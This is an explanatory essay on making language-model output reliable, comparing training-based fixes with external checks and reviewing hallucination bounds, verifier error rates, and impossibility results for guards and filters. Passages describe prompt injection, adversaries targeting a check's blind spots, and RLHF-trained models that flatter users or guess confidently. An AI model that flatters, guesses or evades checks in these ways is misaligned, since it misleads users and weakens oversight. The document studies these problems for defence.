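# Fixing a model's behaviour from inside or checking its output against external ground truth

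## Two ways to make a model's output reliable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes give false dates, cite papers that don't exist, or write code that crashes. A developer can make these mistakes less frequent by changing the model, either by training it more or by directly editing its internal numbers. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and check its output against something outside it, such as a document or a list of permitted items, before anyone relies on the output.

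OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes using both remedies on one small problem. Software that calls a model often needs the answer in a fixed layout, because another program will read it and will fail if a bracket is missing. OpenAI first trained a model to follow complicated layouts, which raised its score on the company's own test to 93%. It then added software that blocks any text the layout forbids, which raised the score to 100%. Training made malformed answers less likely, and blocking made them impossible unless the model refused the request or ran out of room before finishing. Both remedies leave a specification gap, a difference between what a check tests and what the user wants, because a record with the right layout can still hold the wrong number.

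### How a model writes, and what training changes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words: "learning" may be one token, or two ("learn" and "-ing"). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3. One token is then drawn at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x as a product:

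P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The last few percent of reliability are hard to get by training because small per-token risks compound. If each token in a 200-token record has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the layout, the whole record comes out clean with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Training can greatly reduce the per-token risk, but these models normally give every token a probability above zero, including tokens that would break the layout.

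The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers in its network that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them to make the next token in a large text collection more probable (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3). The result is a model that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered "George W. Bush" and then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

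Fine-tuning is that further training, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In its supervised form the examples are prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

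1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a lead of 2 points means about an 88% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. Reinforcement learning then shifts the weights towards high-scoring answers. As Lambert explains, this training works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid, but the score is at best a stand-in for the real goal. People can prefer a false answer, and *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that models still tell users what they want to hear after this kind of training.

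### Where the standard sits, and when it acts

An internal fix changes the model's weights or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) to try to make an unwanted output less likely. An external check tests or limits an output using a standard of correctness kept outside the model, called the ground truth. This might be a registry, a document or a proof checker. For code, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) lists test suites, reference implementations and formal specifications.

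*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sorts correction methods by criteria that include where the feedback comes from and when it acts. It counts any other trained model as an external source. That definition is too broad for this comparison, because a second model judging from memory has errors of its own and no ground truth. Here, a second model counts as an external check when it compares the answer with a document that someone can open. With that change, the two criteria give six categories of methods.

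| When it acts | Standard kept in weights | Standard kept outside |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Fine-tuning, RLHF, editing weights | Tests or proof checkers used as a reward |
| During generation | Steering activations | Retrieved documents, constrained decoding |
| After generation | The model reviews its own answer | Running code, registry lookup, allowlist |

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and puts them in the prompt so that the model answers from them. Constrained decoding, the method in OpenAI's example, gives zero probability to every next token that would break a given rule. An allowlist is a list of permitted items or actions, and the system refuses everything else. Steering alters the model's computation while it writes, without changing its weights. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines several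 methods of this kind, including steering.

The difference between the columns affects what a developer can do with the standard afterwards. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* argues that training hides the standard, so users cannot inspect what the model learned, confirm a particular claim, or trace an output to the examples behind it. A registry has none of these problems. Anyone with access can read an entry and correct it, and the correction applies to the next output without retraining. But somebody has to maintain the registry, and for many questions, such as whether a summary is fair or advice is wise, nobody does or could.

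Definitions of hallucination differ in which ground truth they use. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the sources given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, under which a hallucination is output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. It treats correctness about the world as a separate matter, "factuality", which needs an oracle outside the model. By this definition, a model that faithfully repeats an error from its training text has not hallucinated. The broad sense is more useful here, since acting on the error has the same consequences for the user wherever it came from. The distinction still affects the choice of remedy, because discovering that the training text was wrong or has gone out of date takes a source outside the model.

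Several methods fit both categories in the table. When developers use an outside check as a training reward, ground truth shapes the weights, but the model's answers to users go unchecked unless someone runs the check again. RAG supplies an outside document, but the weights still determine how closely the answer follows it. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains the model to carry out, in its own reasoning, checks that other researchers run after generation. The aim is to improve abstention, in which the model declines to answer, for instance by saying it does not know. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) had the same difficulty when they sorted the literature by stage in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, and they allowed a study to belong to several classes.

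### How much error a check leaves

Suppose that a share e of a model's outputs is wrong, and that a check stands between the model and the user. The coverage of a check is the share of outputs, or of ways to be wrong, that it can test at all; let c be its coverage of the errors. A miss is a wrong output that the check tests and accepts; let m be the share of the covered errors that it misses. A wrong output can then get through in two ways. It can lie outside the coverage, as e(1 − c) of all outputs do, or it can lie inside and slip past, as ecm of them do. No output does both, so the share of all outputs that are wrong and reach the user is

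e(1 − c) + ecm = e(1 − c + cm)

If a model produces 1,000 outputs with e = 10%, c = 80% and m = 5%, 100 of them are wrong. The check cannot test 20 of those and accepts 4 of the 80 it can test, so 24 wrong outputs, or 2.4% of the total, reach the user.

The check also rejects some correct outputs. At a false rejection rate of 2%, it rejects 18 of the 900 correct outputs along with the 76 wrong ones it catches, so nearly one rejection in five discards a correct output. The user receives 906 outputs, of which 24, about 2.6%, are wrong.

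Most of the remaining errors are in outputs the check doesn't cover. Even if the check caught every error in the outputs it covers, 20 wrong outputs would still get through. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% with the same miss rate would reduce the 24 to between 14 and 15. An internal fix lowers e instead, and halving e would halve the result to 1.2% if c and m stayed the same. However, they may change with the model, and Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites evidence that the errors of stronger models are harder to detect.

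A miss rate of 5% is also optimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one model used as a checker produced 33.6% false positives (misses) and 16.2% false negatives (false rejections) on a set of mathematics problems. At those rates, 47 wrong outputs in the example would get through and 146 good ones would be lost. Another model, tested on a set that included artificially corrupted answers, missed only 2.0% of the wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. In the example, it would let 22 wrong outputs through and reject 353 good ones.

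Running more checks and delivering only what passes them all can reduce errors further. If two checks each missed 5% of the covered errors independently, together they would miss 0.25%. Han shows that the real figure is usually higher, because some errors fool a given kind of checker far more easily than others, so errors that survive the first check are disproportionately likely to survive the second. In Han's model case, half the candidate answers are wrong and each check accepts 30% of the errors on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same error. Five such checks would leave 4.7% of the accepted answers wrong, about twenty times the 0.2% that five independent checks would leave. Errors that a family of checks can never catch have the same effect as the uncovered share 1 − c, and they remain however many checks from that family are added.

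Adding checks can even make accepted answers less reliable. Han's second calculation includes correct answers that the checks tend to reject, and the share of correct answers among those accepted peaks at 79% with five checks, then falls to 62% with twenty. (If the system can keep generating until something passes, false rejections mainly cause delay.) These calculations use assumed distributions, and Han had yet to measure the correlation in real systems. Still, they imply that when several safeguards are layered, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) advises, the layers have to fail on different things. Han therefore recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence, or bringing in an outside oracle, rather than adding another check of the same kind.

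### Shift and attack

All of these percentages are averages over a particular mix of inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a method receives in use and those it was trained or tested on, and it can change e, c and m separately. Harder questions raise e. Coverage drops when users ask about items too new for the registry. The miss rate can rise when a checker is used on an unfamiliar kind of text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges validated on one model's outputs get worse on another's, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that detectors reading a model's activations perform poorly on long inputs and long conversations.

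Here is the earlier example again, with one quantity changed at a time and false rejections held at 2% of correct outputs.

| Change | Wrong outputs delivered | All outputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| e rises from 10% to 20% | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| c falls from 80% to 50% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| m rises from 5% to 30% | 4.4% | 7.4% |

Each change roughly doubles the harm, but only the first increases the check's refusals. The other two reduce refusals, which a developer who monitors nothing else could mistake for an improvement. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs someone to grade a fresh sample of delivered outputs.

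An adversary chooses inputs, documents or data to make the system fail. A common attack is prompt injection, which tries to make a model act against its user by hiding instructions in material the model reads. The average of 2.4% is a poor guide to how often an adversary will succeed, because the adversary has no reason to spread attempts evenly over the errors and will look for the 20% that the check cannot test, or for those it tests and accepts. On inputs chosen that way, the factor 1 − c + cm approaches 1, which means the check stops almost no errors. Even an unskilled adversary gains from repetition. If each try succeeds with probability 2.4%, independently of the rest, the probability of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, about 91%.

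*The Synthetic Web* (2026) shows how little an ordinary score can reveal about this. It scored the same search agents in small simulated internets under standard and adversarial conditions. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% and o3's fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5's lead over o3 shrank from nearly 17 points to 1.5.

So a method can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness to reworded instructions as accuracy on the rewordings divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This measure suits natural variation, and they leave adversarial attacks out of scope. They also exclude safety violations from their overall score, because an average would hide the risk from a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.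 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also treats generalising beyond the training data and withstanding attack as distinct problems. It cites a public contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A developer can estimate the effect of a shift in inputs by sampling the new ones, but testing resistance to attack requires someone to try to break the system. *Open Problems* warns that such trials regularly fail to find the weaknesses before release.

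## Why recognising a wrong answer can be easier than avoiding one

The arithmetic so far took the model's error rate and the check's miss rate as given, but mathematical results limit how low these rates can go. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a pretrained model makes errors when writing statements at least about twice as often as it would when classifying them as valid or invalid. The intuition is that writing a valid statement involves ruling out every invalid one the model could have written instead, while a classifier only has to judge one statement.

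### Using a generator as a classifier

The proof uses a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements (V) and errors (E). "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors. This assumption favours the model, since real text contains many. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a statement drawn from p̂ is an error.

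Anyone who can see these probabilities can turn the model into a classifier. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. To test this classifier, draw half the statements from the training distribution, so that they are all valid, and the other half uniformly at random from the errors. Kalai and colleagues call this the is-it-valid (IIV) problem and write err_iiv for the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong. Their Theorem 1 holds for any model:

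err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid statements, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold. Let T be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of the training distribution that does.

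The proof treats statements inside and outside T separately. Each error inside T adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's mistake rate, because the errors share half the test equally. The model writes each of these errors with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Outside T, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. Valid statements make up only half the test, so the training distribution gives the rejected ones twice the weight they have in the test. The model's own output must put the same total weight outside T, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of that weight can fall on valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

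Successful pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the statements in T too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would fit the training text better.

In a toy example of the theorem, there are 100 people, and every plausible statement either gives one of them a birthday or is "I don't know". Of these statements, 101 are valid and 36,400 are errors. The training distribution mentions all 100 birthdays equally often and never includes "I don't know", but the model's training sample happens to leave out 20 of the birthdays. A calibrated model gives 1% probability to each of the 80 birthdays in the sample and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all possible dates for the other 20 people. An abstaining model also gives 1% to each of the 80 but puts the remaining 20% on "I don't know".

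| | Calibrated model | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate, err_iiv | 10% | 10% |
| Valid statements per error | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Miscalibration, δ | 0 | 20% |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 19.7% | None |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 0 |

As classifiers, both models wrongly reject the 20 true birthdays missing from the sample, a false rejection rate of 20%, and accept no false ones. This is one sense in which recognising a wrong answer can be easier than avoiding one. The classifier can reject everything outside the sample, whereas a calibrated generator has to draw a fifth of its output from outside it.

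The split is only this clean in the example, though. The false statements in the IIV test are random, while a check in use has to catch the errors that the model actually writes, which tend to be the ones with high probability. A low err_iiv therefore doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. The inequality implies that a calibrated model that classifies badly must also generate badly, but one that classifies well may still generate badly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, argues that the factor of 2 can't be made much larger, because misclassification can approach one half for facts with no pattern and no error rate can exceed 100%.

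### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can classify words it has rarely met, and the bound for spelling errors is low. Birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with something that a developer could in principle count. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. If every question has at least W wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

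err ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This leaves out the theorem's correction terms. When they are included, and each birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, a calibrated model is guaranteed to hallucinate on at least 18.9% of birthday facts with a billion training examples, but only 7.7% with a million.

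The singleton rate matters because Alan Turing used it to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the facts in a sample came up only once, about a fifth of further draws will probably be facts missing from the sample. A calibrated model makes statements about such facts at roughly the rate the training text does, and with 365 dates to choose from, it nearly always picks a wrong one. The bound is also close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues give an efficient, calibrated algorithm that errs at most slightly more often than sr.

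The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the rest, and only one way to write it. It also assumes that each question comes up as often in use as in the training data, so it doesn't cover distribution shift, where the error rate may well be higher. For country capitals, which the training data repeats many times, sr is zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. The theorem also doesn't explain every hallucination. Invented references have been a prominent problem, even though published books and articles tend to be mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database, which is a reason to look references up.

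Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A rate of 50% is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

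Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less well calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested. The exact coefficients varied too much between models to give a usable formula. The results are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but they don't give a hallucination rate for a commercial chatbot.

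### Why abstention escapes the bound

The abstaining model in the table makes no errors. It answers "I don't know" a fifth of the time and the training distribution never does, so δ is 20% and the theorem allows an error rate of zero. Pretraining would penalise such a model for fitting the text badly. Later training doesn't have to make the model imitate the text, so it can teach the model to abstain, although scoring rules that reward guessing discourage abstaining.

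For this reason, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" when neither can handle the question. It never errs, isn't calibrated, and answers very few questions. They also cite theoretical work in which, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output.

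Putting more abstentions into the pretraining text wouldn't be enough. A calibrated model would learn how often people write "I don't know", not which facts its own training data left out. Miscalibration isn't good in itself either, since a model that guesses with too much confidence is also miscalibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Losing calibration removes the mathematical obstacle to a low error rate, but errors fall only if the training moves probability towards correct answers and abstentions.

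### Detecting errors with and without labels

A separate detector doesn't have to imitate a text collection, so the bound on pretrained models doesn't apply to it. But it still needs a source for its standard of correctness. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies what a detector can learn from examples.

Here, a "language" is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one, and can check whether any statement belongs to any candidate. It then receives an endless series of true statements, in which every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model under test would produce a given statement. After each example, the detector reports whether the model hallucinates, meaning that it can produce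 at least one false statement. Detection succeeds "in the limit" if every report is correct from some point on.

Suppose that the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that there are three candidates:

- every statement is true;
- every statement except number 1 is true;
- every statement except number 2 is true.

The model under test produces all the statements, so it hallucinates unless the first candidate is the true one. A detector can report a hallucination until statements 1 and 2 have both appeared, and report none after that. If either statement is false, it never appears, so the detector keeps reporting a hallucination and is correct. Similar reasoning works for any finite collection.

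Now let any single statement be the false one, which makes the collection infinite. No detector succeeds here. Suppose one did. Hold back statement 1 and show the detector the others. If this went on forever, statement 1 would be the false one, so the detector must report a hallucination at some point. Then reveal statement 1 and hold back another that has not yet appeared, until the detector again reports a hallucination. Repeat this without end, in an order that eventually reveals every statement. All the statements are then true and the model is free of hallucinations, yet the detector has reported one infinitely many times. The detector fails because it sees only true examples, so it can't distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet.

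Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is possible exactly when the language is identifiable in the limit, meaning that a learner given the same examples could eventually settle on the right candidate. If a learner can identify the true language, a detector can check the model's statements against it one by one. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can use it to test each candidate as though it were a model's output. The learner discards candidates that the detector flags or that lack one of the examples, and the first one left is eventually the true language.

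Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections are identifiable. Each language must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. Statements 1 and 2 are a tell-tale for the first of the three candidates above. In the infinite collection, any finite set of statements also fits a smaller candidate that leaves out something else. (Karbasi and colleagues give a different example of failure, the multiples of each whole number, but this collection is in fact identifiable: the number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i.)

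Labelled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose the series includes every statement, each labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination once it receives a statement labelled false that the model would produce, and reports none until then. This procedure works for every countable collection of languages, including those where correct examples alone are not enough.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on expert feedback, including RLHF. The labels have to carry information that the correct examples lack, but an expert needn't supply each one. If a registry is complete, any item missing from it can be labelled invalid. An encyclopaedia can't provide such labels, because it leaves out most true statements. Completeness therefore matters as much as accuracy when a developer chooses an outside standard.

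The positive result is weaker in practice than "always possible" suggests. The detector wrongly reports that the model is fine until the label on statement 7 arrives, and the theorem gives no limit on how long that takes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs and whether it can cope with wrong labels.

### One limit on training and another on filtering

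Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what an adversary can do when training has made an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α, where α may be tiny but not zero. They also assume that text from the two components differs on average by at least some minimum amount, and that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt.

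Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. The sufficient prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds a fixed amount to that length. Here too, a low average rate is weak evidence of resistance to attack. They note that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. Their assumptions are also hard to confirm, because there is no natural way to extract the components from a real model. Their experiments used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins.

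In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on using filters around a model when training can't be trusted to remove a behaviour. Their main theorem assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles exist, which nobody can solve without using a set amount of computing time. Under that assumption, there are models for which no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones. A separate theorem shows that, for some models and standards of harm, output filters also fail, even if they run for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that lack access to the model's weights and architecture.

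One paper argues against relying on training that merely reweights behaviour, and the other argues against relying on outside filters. They don't contradict each other, because both are existence proofs, the first of a bad prompt and the second of an unfilterable model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real losses.

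They also make an exception for cases where it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful, because an output filter is then trivial to build. Many external checks are similarly easy. Checking whether a bracket is missing or a title is in a catalogue takes very little computation, however much the model used to write the answer.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for the combined effect of both limits in existing models. They placed several types of filter around a range of models and gradually increased the filters' query budgets. The estimated rate of harmful output fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model and filter type.

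This is weak evidence for a floor that no filter could get below. Dutt and colleagues identified harm by keywords, which can flag harmless text and miss harm phrased in other words. Given Han's calculations on repeated checks, we would also expect a plateau from adding more filtering of the same kind, even without such a floor.

### Worst cases and average rates

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite string, they prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output violates it. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform some harmful action is in general undecidable, for the same reason that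 no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

If a policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. But if those outputs were all longer than anything the model is likely to write, a user might never see one. Amer and colleagues explain that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on the average error.

The same caution applies to the two limits on training and filtering. Wolf and colleagues prove that a bad prompt exists under their assumptions, but they don't establish how many attempts an adversary would need to find one. Ball and colleagues don't establish whether a particular product resembles the model in their proof. Of the theorems in this section, only the bound on pretrained models concerns an average rate, and a model can avoid that bound by abstaining. A developer still has to measure how often a deployed system fails.

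Most of these obstacles disappear when validity can be checked against a finite list, such as a list of existing software packages. Membership is decidable and quick to check, and anything not on the list counts as invalid. Amer and colleagues show that exact enforcement is possible in principle whenever outputs have a bounded length. However, exact enforcement would still leave the specification gap, and it may be too slow to use, so Ball and colleagues' result on computing time is relevant here too.

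Checking later can also make an impossible task possible. No guard can determine, for every program a model might write, whether the program would attempt a forbidden action. But Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a named set of actions if it sees each action just before it happens and can stop it. The monitor only has to recognise the action, not predict it from the program's text.

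If a rule depends on meaning or effect and no such monitor is available, they recommend defining the rule by an acceptable error rate for a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary.

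## Training a model not to make things up

A model can avoid the lower bound on pretrained models' errors by answering "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but pretraining doesn't teach it when to do so. Developers try to teach this afterwards by training on human preferences, answers ranked by factual accuracy, examples of abstention, or a score that penalises wrong answers. These methods differ mainly in who or what decides that an answer was wrong.

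### What raters reward

In RLHF, the reward model's score r stands in for people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to maximise

average r − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Answers resembling those that raters liked become more probable, and whether an answer is true matters only if it affects the raters' choices.

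Suppose a model's guess at a question is right 30% of the time, and raters compare the guess with "I don't know". They look up the facts in 20% of cases, where they prefer a right guess to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong guess. In the other cases they can't tell whether the guess is right, and they pick the fluent, specific answer 80% of the time. The guess then wins 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 70% of the comparisons, although it is wrong 70% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the guess about 0.85 higher than the abstention. With β = 0.5, a model that was equally likely to guess and to abstain before training would end up guessing about 84% of the time. Abstention would win most comparisons only if raters looked up more than 60% of the answers.

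These numbers are invented, but raters do make this kind of mistake. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had people solve 315 simple tasks without searching the web or using a calculator, and 80.3% of their answers were right. When one task asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. A rater with the same false belief would mark down a model that said the event never happened.

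Written grading instructions can favour guessing too. Kalai and colleagues examined WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply with some factual errors or hallucinations can be rated "fair" (5 or 6), while one that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" may well score lower than a reply with made-up facts.

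RLHF can still reduce hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the methods that have done so. In the example, the same training would favour accuracy if raters could check most answers. RLHF works worst on obscure facts, which the model is also most likely to get wrong after pretraining.

### Ranking answers by their facts

Preference tuning for factual accuracy replaces the rater's impression with a count of errors. The developer samples several answers to one prompt, splits each into separate claims, compares the claims with a reference text, and labels the answer with the better score as preferred. A common algorithm for the training itself, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

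−ln σ(β [ln(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − ln(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

P is the model in training, P₀ is the model at the start, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The quantity falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The reference text affects only the labels, so this method still fixes the model from inside.

The effect of training depends heavily on how the developer turns claims into a score. Suppose one answer makes three claims, all correct, and another makes twenty, of which eighteen are correct. The short answer scores higher if the developer measures the share of correct claims, but the long one scores higher if the developer counts them. If each correct claim earns one point and each wrong claim loses L points, the scores are 3 and 18 − 2L, so the long answer scores higher whenever L is below 7.5. A model trained on the share alone can raise its score by saying less, and a developer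 could mistake the higher score for better knowledge.

### Teaching "I don't know"

To fine-tune a model on abstentions, the developer first has to find out what it knows. The developer pairs questions the model can answer with their correct answers and the rest with "I don't know", then uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model these replies. The developer hopes the model will also abstain on other questions it can't answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Kang and colleagues (2024) that gives some support for this. They found that when fine-tuned models get unfamiliar questions, they imitate the replies that accompanied unfamiliar questions in training. If those replies were abstentions, the model should abstain.

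Sorting the questions is harder than it sounds. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes a sorting method that illustrates the difficulty, though it was built for a different purpose. The researchers put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then defined four categories. The last column below gives the model's accuracy on new questions from each category after they fine-tuned it on facts from the second.

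| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 69.9% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples sometimes right | 17% | 12.1% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 1.0% |

A developer who labels only the last category "I don't know" will train the model to answer weakly known questions, most of which it gets wrong. Whether the model should answer questions in the second category, 69.9% of which it gets right, depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the harm is three times as great, answering gives an average of 0.699 − 3 × 0.301, or about −0.2 per question, and abstaining would be better.

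The labels also describe a particular model at a particular time. If the developer reuses them for a larger model, or for the same model after more training, some of them will train it to deny knowledge it has.

### When the training examples contain new facts

The opposite mistake is to train the model to give correct answers it didn't know. A common conjecture was that this teaches a model to state things without grounds. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on question sets of a fixed size and varying the share of facts the model didn't know. They then measured accuracy on separate questions that the model could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining.

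The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and they had substantially lowered its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on the highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

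A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same for unknown facts. Fitting an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as fitting a known one raised it. Gekhman and colleagues recommended stopping training early or removing the unknown examples. Both remedies largely keep new facts out of the model, so they don't help a developer who wants to add some.

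Later researchers looked for ways to add facts safely. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damaged what it knew about others, and that mixing old facts back in only partly fixed this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reported some success from adding a small number of known facts late in training.

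In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) removed most of the damage that fine-tuning on new facts does to a model's existing knowledge. They trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained on known facts alone, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

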